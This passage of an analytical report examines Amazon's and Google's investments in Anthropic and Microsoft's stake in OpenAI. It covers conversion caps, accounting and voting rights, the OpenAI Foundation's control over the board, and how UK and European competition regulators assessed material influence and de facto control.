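Merger law is the most obvious possible reason for the cap. Newsquawk observes that nonvoting preferred stock has historically kept investments like Amazon's outside formal merger review, although competition authorities have still taken an interest in them. In the United States, this is mostly because the stock is nonvoting, since the filing rules apply to voting securities, and a 12% limit adds little. The limit could be more useful abroad. In the UK, for example, guidance says the competition authority may examine a shareholding at 15%, and Amazon's stake has stayed just below that by the most commonly used count.

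Accounting is at least as plausible. US rules presume that an investor with 20% of a company's voting stock has significant influence over it, and an investor with such influence must normally use the equity method, as Microsoft does for OpenAI. Amazon has no voting stock, so the presumption doesn't apply directly. But accountants also consider other signs of influence, including large transactions between the two companies and dependence on the investor's technology, and Amazon's relationship with Anthropic has both. With 23.6% of the company, Amazon would find it harder to argue that it lacks significant influence.

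The difference could greatly affect Amazon's reported profit. Under the equity method, Amazon would no longer record a gain each time Anthropic's valuation rose. Amazon booked $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg.

Conversion would also make Amazon's profits less stable, even if it never had to use the equity method. Amazon excludes changes in the notes' value from its net income, but changes in the value of listed shares are normally included. The shares behind the rollover notes were worth about $128 billion at the offer price, so after conversion a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce Amazon's pre-tax profit for the quarter by almost $13 billion. Amazon's net income in the first quarter of 2026 was $30.3 billion, as The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years* reported, and that included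 a large gain on Anthropic.

Securities law is a weaker explanation. Lenders to listed companies often cap their conversions at 4.99% or 9.99%, because US rules require extra disclosure from investors who own more than 5% of a class of voting stock and restrict trading by those who own more than 10%. A 12% limit is too high to avoid either threshold, and the rules generally don't apply to nonvoting stock.

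Amazon may have originally agreed to a limit because of merger review or accounting. It may have kept the limit at the listing for the simpler reason that waiving it would have gained Amazon very little. The notes already give Amazon the benefit of any rise in the share price. They rank ahead of stock if Anthropic fails, and their conversion price drops if the shares ever trade below about $3.37. Converting would give Amazon no vote, and Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends.

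That changes when the notes fall due. At the average conversion price, the rollover notes represent only about $5.2 billion of the original loan. Unless the contract bases the cash repayment on the value of the shares, Amazon would give up stock worth $128 billion at the offer price for a small fraction of that in cash. Before that happened, it would almost certainly waive the limit or sell shares to make room under it.

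By selling shares, Amazon could stay within the ownership limit and still convert its notes. Each share it sold would let it convert notes into roughly one more share at the end of the quarter. Over several quarters, Amazon could sell about 1.5 billion shares, more than a tenth of the company, and still hold about as many as it had at the listing.

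## Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI and appears to have a vote on some matters, unlike Amazon and Google with their stakes in Anthropic. Microsoft doesn't control OpenAI, because a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. The terms of the stake changed almost completely in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit controlled the company before and after.

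### The capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shares to sell. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion that July. Further investments in 2021 and 2023 brought the total to $13 billion, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. The decision describes the terms at length but redacts many passages.

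The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company. Each investor could receive up to a set multiple of its investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI announced in 2019 that its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money and that it expected lower multiples for later ones. It has not disclosed the caps that applied by 2025.

This cap limited an investor's returns but not its ownership or votes, so a capped investor could in principle have controlled OpenAI. If an investor put in $10 billion with returns capped at ten times that amount, its payments would stop at $100 billion whether it held 10% of the company or 90%, and it would keep any votes it had after the payments stopped.

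OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary became a limited liability company, a form in which the owners' agreement sets who manages the business and what the owners vote on. OpenAI's agreement put a company wholly owned by the nonprofit in charge of strategy and daily management. Microsoft and the other investors could vote only on typical investor protections, which usually cover matters such as changes to the investors' own rights. Microsoft therefore would not have gained the power to choose a chief executive even if it had bought out every other investor.

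The gap between ownership and control was therefore even wider than it is at Anthropic. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, put Microsoft's holding at 49% of the operating company. The nonprofit's equity was only about 2%, according to a 2023 press report cited in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring. In December 2023, however, a Microsoft spokesman said that Microsoft owned no part of OpenAI and was simply entitled to a share of its profits.

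OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that its mission took precedence over making a profit.

The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft one right over the nonprofit itself, which was to appoint a director to the board that controlled the rest of OpenAI. Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreement, which came with a $10 billion investment, left it out. Microsoft may have wanted to avoid attention from competition authorities. One director would have been a small minority, but would have known what the board was planning and could have argued against it.

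Microsoft gained the right to appoint a nonvoting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023. The nonprofit's board had dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, without consulting Microsoft, its largest investor, and then reinstated him. Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024 and, as far as the published terms show, has had no formal role on the board since.

### How an investor protection became leverage

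In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to replace the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation that had ordinary stock. To do that, OpenAI had to convert Microsoft's capped claim into shares, and a right Microsoft held under their existing agreement made it hard to proceed without Microsoft's consent.

The Competition and Markets Authority redacted the name of the right, so its exact scope is unknown. In October 2024, OpenAI told the regulator that Microsoft had an incentive to use the right as leverage over the restructuring and so increase its influence. The regulator classed the right as a type of financial investor protection, and said the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

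OpenAI was not neutral, since it was renegotiating with Microsoft at the time, and it had earlier told the same regulator that Microsoft had no material influence over it. But the complaint fits OpenAI's position. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring. Delay put that money at risk, while Microsoft could continue under the existing agreement, which ran until 2030.

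Microsoft agreed in October 2025, and the final terms show what each side gained.

| Term | Before the recapitalisation | After 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on profits | Capped at a multiple of the investment | Uncapped, in proportion to shares held |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Runs through 2032 and includes AGI |
| Cloud computing | First refusal on new capacity, and exclusive supply for services sold to software developers | Exclusivity ended, at least in part; OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
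| OpenAI's freedom to raise capital | Restricted | Restrictions lifted |

(AGI means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. An independent panel now has to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built it.)

Fortune (2025) values Microsoft's new stake at about $135 billion, more than ten times what it had invested. Microsoft's percentage fell, but removing the cap on its profits could easily be worth more than the percentage it lost. Suppose the old deal paid Microsoft 49% of profits up to a total of $100 billion and the new one pays 27% without limit. If OpenAI distributes $150 billion over its lifetime, Microsoft gets $73.5 billion under the old terms and $40.5 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI distributes $1 trillion, Microsoft gets $100 billion under the old terms and $270 billion under the new ones. The new terms are better once total distributions pass about $370 billion.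 The real payment schedule was more complicated and the $100 billion cap is hypothetical, but with any cap, the uncapped stake pays more once distributions are large enough.

One consent right does not explain all of this. Microsoft also held the exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied most of its computers, and OpenAI had its own reasons to keep such a large partner content. Still, lawyers treat this kind of right as routine and passive, and it gave Microsoft no say in which models OpenAI built. It became valuable when OpenAI needed to change its legal form, which a lab growing this quickly is likely to need to do sooner or later.

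### Who elects OpenAI's directors now

OpenAI's first restructuring plan could have brought Microsoft much closer to control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that OpenAI originally proposed to remove the nonprofit from oversight of the business. The nonprofit would have become a minority stockholder, with between 9% and 19% of the equity according to Not For Private Gain's reading of press reports. Stockholders would have elected the board, and Microsoft would probably have been the largest stockholder, with the most votes unless OpenAI had given it shares with fewer votes.

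The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, insisted that the nonprofit keep control. OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025. Under the final version, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

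The Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of stock, not through its 26% stake. OpenAI also calls this stock Class N, although it does the opposite of Anthropic's Class N stock. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the Foundation's board sole power to appoint directors for as long as the Foundation holds this stock. Fried and Reiter, citing OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, report that a single share is enough. Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, notes that the certificate authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, and the one share above the round number is presumably the Class N share.

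The Foundation could sell all its ordinary stock and still choose the company's board. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so an investor could not buy control of either board.

Microsoft's shares seem to carry three kinds of vote:

- **Removing directors.** Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.
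- **Mergers and charter amendments.** Delaware law gives stockholders a vote on these unless their shares are nonvoting, and nothing in the attorneys general's terms takes it away from Microsoft.
- **Electing directors.** The certificate reportedly gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in these elections, which implies that some other shares have a vote too. If Microsoft's do, it can't change the result.

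Microsoft's stake was at first large enough to block the removal of a director, assuming one vote per share. Shares outside the Foundation made up 74% of the company in October 2025, so a removal needed the support of outside holders with about 49.3% of the company. Holders other than Microsoft and the Foundation had 47%, so they could not remove a director without Microsoft's help. Microsoft also needed the support of holders with nearly half of that 47% to remove one.

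Fried and Reiter conclude that investors' power to remove directors has "little bite", since the Foundation can immediately replace a removed director with someone it prefers. Not For Private Gain expresses more concern that investors could use the power against directors who put the mission ahead of profit. Both points seem right. The vote can't give Microsoft a board it likes, but the prospect of public dismissal might make individual directors more cautious about upsetting investors, who could remove three people a year from a board of nine.

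The important consent rights now belong to the Foundation. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to agree to a sale of the company or of material assets, change its public benefit mission or issue more of the special stock. Except for shares issued in acquisitions, it also needs approval to create stock that votes on directors or give existing stock that vote. Microsoft therefore couldn't merge with OpenAI without the Foundation's approval, even if every other stockholder supported the deal.

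The attorneys general's terms mention no comparable right for Microsoft. Its old right over restructuring came from an agreement for a corporate form that OpenAI has abandoned, and the end of the restrictions on raising capital suggests that Microsoft gave up at least part of its say. But Microsoft may still hold vetoes, because the certificate authorises several series of preferred stock, and investors often attach vetoes to such stock or put them in private contracts.

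### Whether the Foundation is independent

All this depends on the Foundation using its powers independently, and the evidence that it will is mixed. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so most of the people who could dismiss the company's directors were company directors themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that the Foundation still had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

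The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a model release, and OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider investors' financial interests in decisions about safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Delayed or halted releases can cost Microsoft money because it sells products built on OpenAI's models.

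The Foundation may be an effective barrier to Microsoft even if it is too close to OpenAI's management to guard the mission well. Not For Private Gain argues in a footnote that if the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their appointment power would chiefly strengthen them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. The *Financial Times* had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers to fend off a hostile bid from Elon Musk.

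### The stake in 2026

Sources disagree about how much of OpenAI Microsoft now owns. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, an article on a Polish technology site, gives 27%, citing Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026. A blog post carried by Bubbles cites the same percentage from the report for the quarter to March. Siegler estimates 23%, allowing for OpenAI's later share sales.

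The lower figure is probably closer. CentrumXP gives the stake's value as $135 billion, exactly its value at the recapitalisation, so the annual report may be repeating the terms of that deal. OpenAI's valuation has risen since then. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, up from $130 billion. Microsoft started with slightly more stock than the Foundation, and new share sales dilute both equally, so its stake should be worth a little over $200 billion whatever the percentage is.

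Some reports, including *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation and extends Microsoft partnership* (Chambers), also give an older figure of 32.5%. That was Microsoft's stake before counting the funding rounds that preceded the recapitalisation.

Dilution to 23% would have ended Microsoft's ability to block the removal of directors. The Foundation's stake would have fallen to about 22%, leaving other investors with about 55%. Removing a director would have taken about 52%, so the other investors could have done it without Microsoft, but only if nearly all of them agreed. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Those shares would dilute Microsoft again.

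Microsoft's percentage stake in OpenAI has fallen, but the post on Bubbles reports $5.9 billion of net gains on the investment in the nine months to March 2026, compared with $2.7 billion of losses a year earlier. Most of the gain came from the recapitalisation. Under the equity method, an investor can record a profit when its percentage stake falls if the company has more assets than before.

The two companies renegotiated their partnership again in April 2026. CentrumXP reports that the change allowed OpenAI to work with Amazon and its cloud service but kept OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft seems to have lost more of its exclusivity but kept most of the expected sales. Its revenue from commercial agreements with OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June, about twice the $11.9 billion it had paid of its $13 billion funding commitment.

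The April changes probably didn't affect Microsoft's voting rights. OpenAI's charter sets the votes attached to its shares, and Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not amended it between the restructuring and September 2026. A private contract could still have changed Microsoft's consent rights.

### Which barrier would be easier to undo

Microsoft has votes at OpenAI but can't use them to decide who runs the company, because another body appoints the directors. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic, have no general vote there, and the founders and the trust choose its directors. Anthropic therefore has one more protection against its suppliers than OpenAI has.

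OpenAI's barrier is procedurally simpler to remove. The Foundation's board could give up its special stock, and the California agreement leaves that decision to the board. Stockholders would then presumably elect the directors, and Microsoft would have one of the two largest blocks of votes without buying more shares. If many small holders didn't vote, its 23% stake could make up a much larger share of the votes cast.

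Amazon and Google, as Anthropic's suppliers, would gain much less from a single change. Anthropic's founders and a willing board could give Class N stock voting rights, but that alone wouldn't let the two companies choose a director.

The legal obstacles, however, are greater at OpenAI than at Anthropic. The Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission, and the attorneys general can go to court if the directors breach it. The Foundation must also give both attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. Anthropic began as a company, and no charity regulator oversees its structure. Fried and Reiter, writing before Anthropic published its charter, thought that a large enough majority of its stockholders could dismiss the trust, while OpenAI's investors had no such power over the nonprofit. Mowshowitz later read the filings as giving Anthropic's founders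 and employees the power to overrule the trust, which would still leave the decision inside the company.

On balance, Anthropic's nonvoting term is easier to undo, but losing OpenAI's appointment right would be more serious. The attorneys general make a deliberate surrender of that right unlikely, at least while they are paying attention. It is more likely to weaken in a stock-market listing, since companies usually rewrite their charters when they list, as Anthropic did. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive.

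## How UK and European regulators tested the stakes for control

Competition authorities can consider what an investor is able to do in practice, as well as the votes it has under a company's charter. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did this for Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Between September 2024 and March 2025, it closed all three cases after deciding that none of the partnerships was a merger it could review, but its position on control differed in each case.

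| Partnership | Date of decision | Control | Size in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No conclusion | Too small on both tests |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Too small on turnover; no conclusion on share of supply |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, at a high level, but no de facto control | No conclusion |

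### The UK test

The Enterprise Act 2002 gives the CMA power over any "relevant merger situation", a term that covers far more than takeovers. A completed deal has to meet three conditions:

1. One business gains some degree of control over another.
2. The deal is large enough in the UK, measured by the target's sales there or by the companies' share of a market.
3. The CMA acts in time. It has four months to send the deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from the date when the important facts came out, whichever is later.

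The lowest level of control is material influence, the ability to influence a company's policy materially without determining it. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without a majority of the votes, and legal control usually means having the majority. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims. The CMA can treat an investor's move from one level up to the next as a new acquisition, but not an increase in influence within the same level.

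Under the CMA's guidance, a holder of more than 25% of the votes usually has material influence, because it can block a UK company's most important resolutions, which need 75% support. The CMA may also examine stakes of 15% or more, and occasionally smaller ones. It can review nonvoting stakes too, because material influence can also come from a board seat, expertise that leads other shareholders to follow the investor's advice, or a supply contract or loan that the company can't do without.

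A deal can meet the size condition through either the target's UK turnover or the share of supply. The turnover must exceed £100 million, up from £70 million before 2025. The share of supply test requires the two companies together to supply or buy at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, and the deal must add to that share. Companies with 20% and 6% of UK chatbot use would therefore meet the test, but a company with 40% would not meet it through a deal with one that had none, because the combined share would not increase.

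Since January 2025 there has also been a "hybrid" test, which doesn't require the two companies to compete. It applies if the acquirer has UK turnover above £350 million (Latham & Watkins, *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime*, 2026) and at least a third of some UK market, and the target has some connection with the UK.

At this first stage the CMA only has to believe that a relevant merger situation "is or may be the case". Because this threshold is low, a finding of no material influence is substantial evidence that the investor lacks it. If the CMA ends its review before considering material influence, its decision provides no evidence either way.

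### Google and Anthropic: no material influence

Only Google got a clear negative answer. In the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the regulator concluded that Google had not acquired even material influence over Anthropic. (Alphabet is Google's parent company.)

Google then held nonvoting shares and notes that could convert only into more nonvoting shares. It supplied computing power to Anthropic and sold access to Claude through Vertex AI, its platform for business customers, but neither arrangement was exclusive. A side letter, a private agreement alongside the main investment contracts, also let Google consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA redacted the other rights in that letter.

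Google had no votes and no director on Anthropic's board, so it had no ordinary way to influence the company as a shareholder. The CMA also checked whether Google could influence Anthropic indirectly through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic replied that, to its knowledge, no trustee had ever worked for Google.

The CMA accepted that consultation rights like Google's could in principle help an investor influence a company's commercial policy. But other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. The CMA thought Google was unlikely to gain material influence through these rights alone, and it found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google in practice.

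The point about other investors is the weaker half of this argument, because several investors can each have material influence over the same company. The CMA acknowledged that several suppliers can. Amazon and Google compete, but both would presumably like Anthropic to keep renting their computers and selling through their cloud marketplaces. On these questions, two investors with the same right to be heard could reinforce each other.

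The CMA also considered whether Google's standing in the industry might give its advice unusual weight. It noted that Amazon had comparable expertise, that most other shareholders were sophisticated investors or had technical knowledge, and that the internal documents showed no sign that anyone gave Google's views special weight.

Anthropic appeared to have arranged its business to avoid depending on one company. Amazon was its main cloud provider in 2023, and Google supplied part of the rest. Customers could get Claude through Amazon, Google or Anthropic itself, and Anthropic kept raising money from various investors. None of the computing, distribution or funding contracts required Google's consent to a particular course of action. The percentages are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have suffered if Google had cut it off.

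The CMA's best evidence came from the large volume of internal documents it reviewed from Google and Anthropic. They showed a lot of contact between the companies, but most of it was technical and concerned how to carry out the supply agreements. Such documents are better evidence than the share terms because an investor can have influence that no contract mentions. But the legal test concerns the ability to influence policy, and the documents would show little sign of that ability if the investor and the company happened to want the same things.

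The CMA's finding also covers only the partnership as it stood in November 2024, before Google committed up to $40 billion of investment and before Anthropic took on its current computing contracts. If a later deal has given Google material influence that it lacked in 2024, the CMA can review that change despite the earlier finding, provided it acts in time.

### Amazon and Anthropic: no conclusion on influence

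The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence, because the partnership did not meet the size condition. Amazon consistently told the regulator that it had no such influence.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) covers the first $4 billion that Amazon invested in Anthropic through convertible notes ($1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024). Amazon became Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to train and run its models on Amazon's AI chips and to help develop later versions of the chips. Amazon could also use Claude in its own products. Like Google, it had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers and to raise concerns with Anthropic about significant business issues.

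The CMA said each of these categories of agreement could contribute to a finding of material influence in certain circumstances. For the computing and distribution contracts, the question would have been whether they made Anthropic dependent enough for Amazon to influence its commercial policy. The case for influence looks stronger for Amazon than for Google, since Amazon was the main supplier and its chips were part of Anthropic's technical plans. That comparison is a guess, because the CMA published no assessment of the evidence.

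Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year was below £70 million, so the deal with Amazon didn't meet the turnover test. For the share-of-supply test, the CMA tried several ways of describing what Amazon and Anthropic sold and measuring their shares, using information from both companies and third parties. They didn't reach 25% on any of these measures. The CMA described Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as two of the leading models, but didn't describe Amazon's Titan models that way. This may be why it left the share-of-supply question open in Google's case.

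The turnover finding is now out of date. Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The UK accounts for about 3% of the world economy, so it is cautious to assume that 1% of that revenue came from the UK. On that assumption, UK sales for the quarter would be $168 million, which exceeds the current annual threshold of £100 million at any exchange rate below $1.68 to the pound. A new deal between Amazon and Anthropic would almost certainly be large enough to review once the test uses Anthropic's 2026 accounts.

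The CMA would then have to answer the question it avoided in 2024, but Anthropic's growth doesn't reopen the original deal, because the four-month period has long passed and a later rise in sales doesn't restart it. The CMA would need a new transaction that raised Amazon's level of control. If Amazon already had material influence in 2024, more shares or a larger supply contract would count only if they gave it de facto control.

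An investor therefore benefits from denying material influence while the CMA can still review its acquisition. Once the deadline has passed, the investor may be better off admitting that influence, because the CMA can then review only the step from material influence to de facto control. Microsoft was in the latter position by 2024.

### Microsoft and OpenAI: high influence but not control

The CMA began its investigation in December 2023, just after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman. During the investigation, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since first investing in July 2019. The CMA agreed, so it only had to decide whether Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto control.

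Microsoft had limited formal rights, but the CMA found that it was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had at times used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA redacted the examples. By early 2025 OpenAI depended somewhat less on Microsoft's money. It had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and had arranged credit from several banks. The nonprofit's board had also grown from four people to ten, and Altman was the only OpenAI executive on it.

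The events of November 2023 were the reason to suspect more than this. OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members: Altman, two other senior OpenAI staff and three outsiders.

- On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Microsoft got less than an hour's notice of the announcement about Altman.
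- On the evening of 19 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new AI laboratory.
- On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened in a public petition to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft confirmed the next morning that it would hire any of them who wanted to come.
- On the evening of 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Two of the outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, agreed to resign, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers were to join the board.

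The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft, which had very little direct contact with the directors during the dispute. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help, but the staff and executives organised the petition themselves. Microsoft had only an indirect say in the new board, through Altman, and the CMA found that this role was not decisive.

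This reading seems right, though the episode is a poor test of de facto control. Microsoft, Altman and most of the staff wanted the same result, so it shows that together they could defeat the board, but not whether Microsoft could have forced a policy on OpenAI that Altman and the staff opposed. Microsoft's power in the episode depended little on its investment terms. Its offer of jobs put pressure on the board because it had the money and computers to let OpenAI's researchers continue their work elsewhere, and it would have had both without owning any part of OpenAI.

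### Exclusive computing and intellectual property

Microsoft could put more lasting pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computing power. For several years it was OpenAI's only supplier, both for research and the products it sold. OpenAI had to buy a series of supercomputers that Microsoft agreed to build, and to run all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's needs grew so quickly that the two companies had to sign further agreements in addition to those for the supercomputers planned in 2023.

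An exclusive supplier can slow a customer down without giving it any instructions. If Microsoft had no spare machines when OpenAI wanted to launch a product, OpenAI couldn't rent any elsewhere. The CMA found that Microsoft's conduct, the details of which it redacted, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. It concluded that control over computing let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI and might weaken OpenAI's incentive to act independently.

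Microsoft loosened these terms on 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision. For new capacity, it replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI must offer the business to Microsoft first but can go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft doesn't supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build additional capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This allowed for Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, which software developers use to access its models.

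The CMA reached its conclusion "particularly in light of recent developments" that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. But it found that Microsoft could still use computing to exert a high degree of influence.

*Open and shut?*, an analysis by the London law firm Macfarlanes, raises the possibility that the companies altered parts of the partnership in response to the CMA's investigation. OpenAI also had a good commercial reason to want more suppliers, so the timing of the changes proves little. The CMA was judging whether Microsoft "currently" had de facto control, and it made no separate finding on whether Microsoft had it in 2023 or 2024, when the exclusive terms were still in force.

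Intellectual property was the other main source of influence. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was exclusive, although OpenAI kept the right to use and sell the technology itself. There were also contractual limits on what OpenAI could do commercially, and some of them involved consent. The CMA's account of how Microsoft used these provisions is mostly redacted, but three episodes are partly visible:

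- In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration didn't go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product through OpenAI's API instead.
- Apple approached OpenAI in the same period about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. That deal did go ahead, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it.
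- In late 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue something that the CMA redacted entirely.

The CMA weighed these against cases in which OpenAI had acted independently. The Apple deal is weak evidence of independence if Microsoft didn't mind it. ChatGPT Enterprise, launched in August 2023, is a better example because it targeted Microsoft's existing business customers. In 2024 OpenAI also connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, which competes with Microsoft's file storage service. Microsoft supplied both examples and had an interest in showing that it lacked control, but the product launches are public.

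The CMA found that Microsoft used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims, but could not determine those plans. For other investors, Macfarlanes says that concrete examples of the smaller company acting against the investor's interests will be important evidence. An investor that wants to stay below the level of de facto control therefore has a reason to let the lab win some disagreements.

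### Why nobody reviewed the 2019 investment

The CMA found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, which is normally enough to meet the control condition. It couldn't act because Microsoft had acquired that influence in 2019 and the deadline had passed years before.

In 2019 the CMA's staff saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. AI was at a much earlier stage, and OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK, so it could not have met the turnover test and the share-of-supply test would have been difficult too. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on 1 February 2023, after investing another $10 billion. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and the new agreements hadn't changed its level of control.

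So the investment was too small to review when Microsoft gained its influence, and by the time OpenAI had become important, the deadline for reviewing that influence had passed. This gap helps early investors in any fast-growing company, but it is especially wide for AI labs, whose sales can grow from nothing to billions of dollars in a few years. Unpublished contract terms may narrow it, because the review period doesn't start until the important facts come out. For example, Google and Anthropic signed the first version of their side letter in October 2022, but the CMA didn't learn of the rights in it until April 2024.

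Germany's Federal Cartel Office had encountered the same gap. On 15 November 2023, two days before Altman's dismissal, it announced that Microsoft had probably gained a "competitively significant influence" over OpenAI in 2019, the lowest level of control in German merger law. But OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany then, so Microsoft had not needed to notify the deal. The office said it would review the deal again if Microsoft increased its influence. The European Commission applies a stricter standard, under which a deal counts as a merger only if the investor gains lasting control through the ability to exercise decisive influence. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The Commission kept asking about the exclusive terms under its ordinary antitrust rules, which apply even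 without a merger.

### Objections to the decisions

Civil society groups have argued that large technology companies structure these deals as partnerships and minority investments to avoid merger scrutiny. The three UK cases support this only in part. The CMA could not review Amazon's deal because Anthropic's UK business was too small, and the deal's structure played no part. Google's case fits the complaint better, because the lack of votes, board seats and exclusive contracts was central to the outcome. But if those terms really left Google without influence, there was no control for a merger authority to review. The complaint is valid where the terms hide influence that exists anyway. Microsoft's case is the best example, and there the CMA did find influence.

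The campaign group Foxglove objected more pointedly to the Microsoft decision. It noted that the CMA had kept the case open for more than a year, then dropped it within weeks of the government installing Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, as the regulator's interim chair. Foxglove took this as a sign that the government had weakened the CMA to please large technology companies.

The CMA was certainly under political pressure, as ministers had told regulators to do more for economic growth. Macfarlanes suggests that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a highly contentious review, although the firm thought the facts supported the result. The timetable also looked strange, because the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day, after 15 months of preliminary work. The formal inquiry into Google's stake lasted almost four weeks, according to the CMA's *Alphabet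 Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

But the same official, Joel Bamford, signed all three decisions, and two of them came before Gurr's appointment. The new computing terms, announced the same week as that appointment, also gave the CMA a reason to reach its conclusion when it did. The timing alone is weak evidence of interference. Outsiders can't settle the question by checking the CMA's reasoning, because much of the evidence it used to place Microsoft just below de facto control is redacted.

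The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, argues that such partnerships increase competition because they give young AI companies money and computing power while leaving them independent. The CMA accepted part of this argument, noting that partnerships can help labs obtain scarce resources and bring their models to market faster, but it also thought that established companies could use them to suppress competitive threats.

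The CMA didn't decide which effect was larger in any of the three cases. In Microsoft's case, it wrote that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership. It had been concerned that Microsoft might restrict other cloud and software companies' access to OpenAI's models. Its other concerns were the market for AI computing, where OpenAI could be an important customer for Microsoft's rivals, and direct competition between the two companies in models and chatbots. Because the CMA found no relevant merger situation, it had no power to pursue any of these concerns as a merger case.

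Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and set rules for its conduct there, whether or not a merger has taken place. Macfarlanes thought an investigation into AI models was unlikely in the next year or two, but expected one into cloud services, where Amazon and Microsoft are the largest suppliers. Conduct rules for cloud companies could address exclusive supply terms directly.

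### Changes to the UK test

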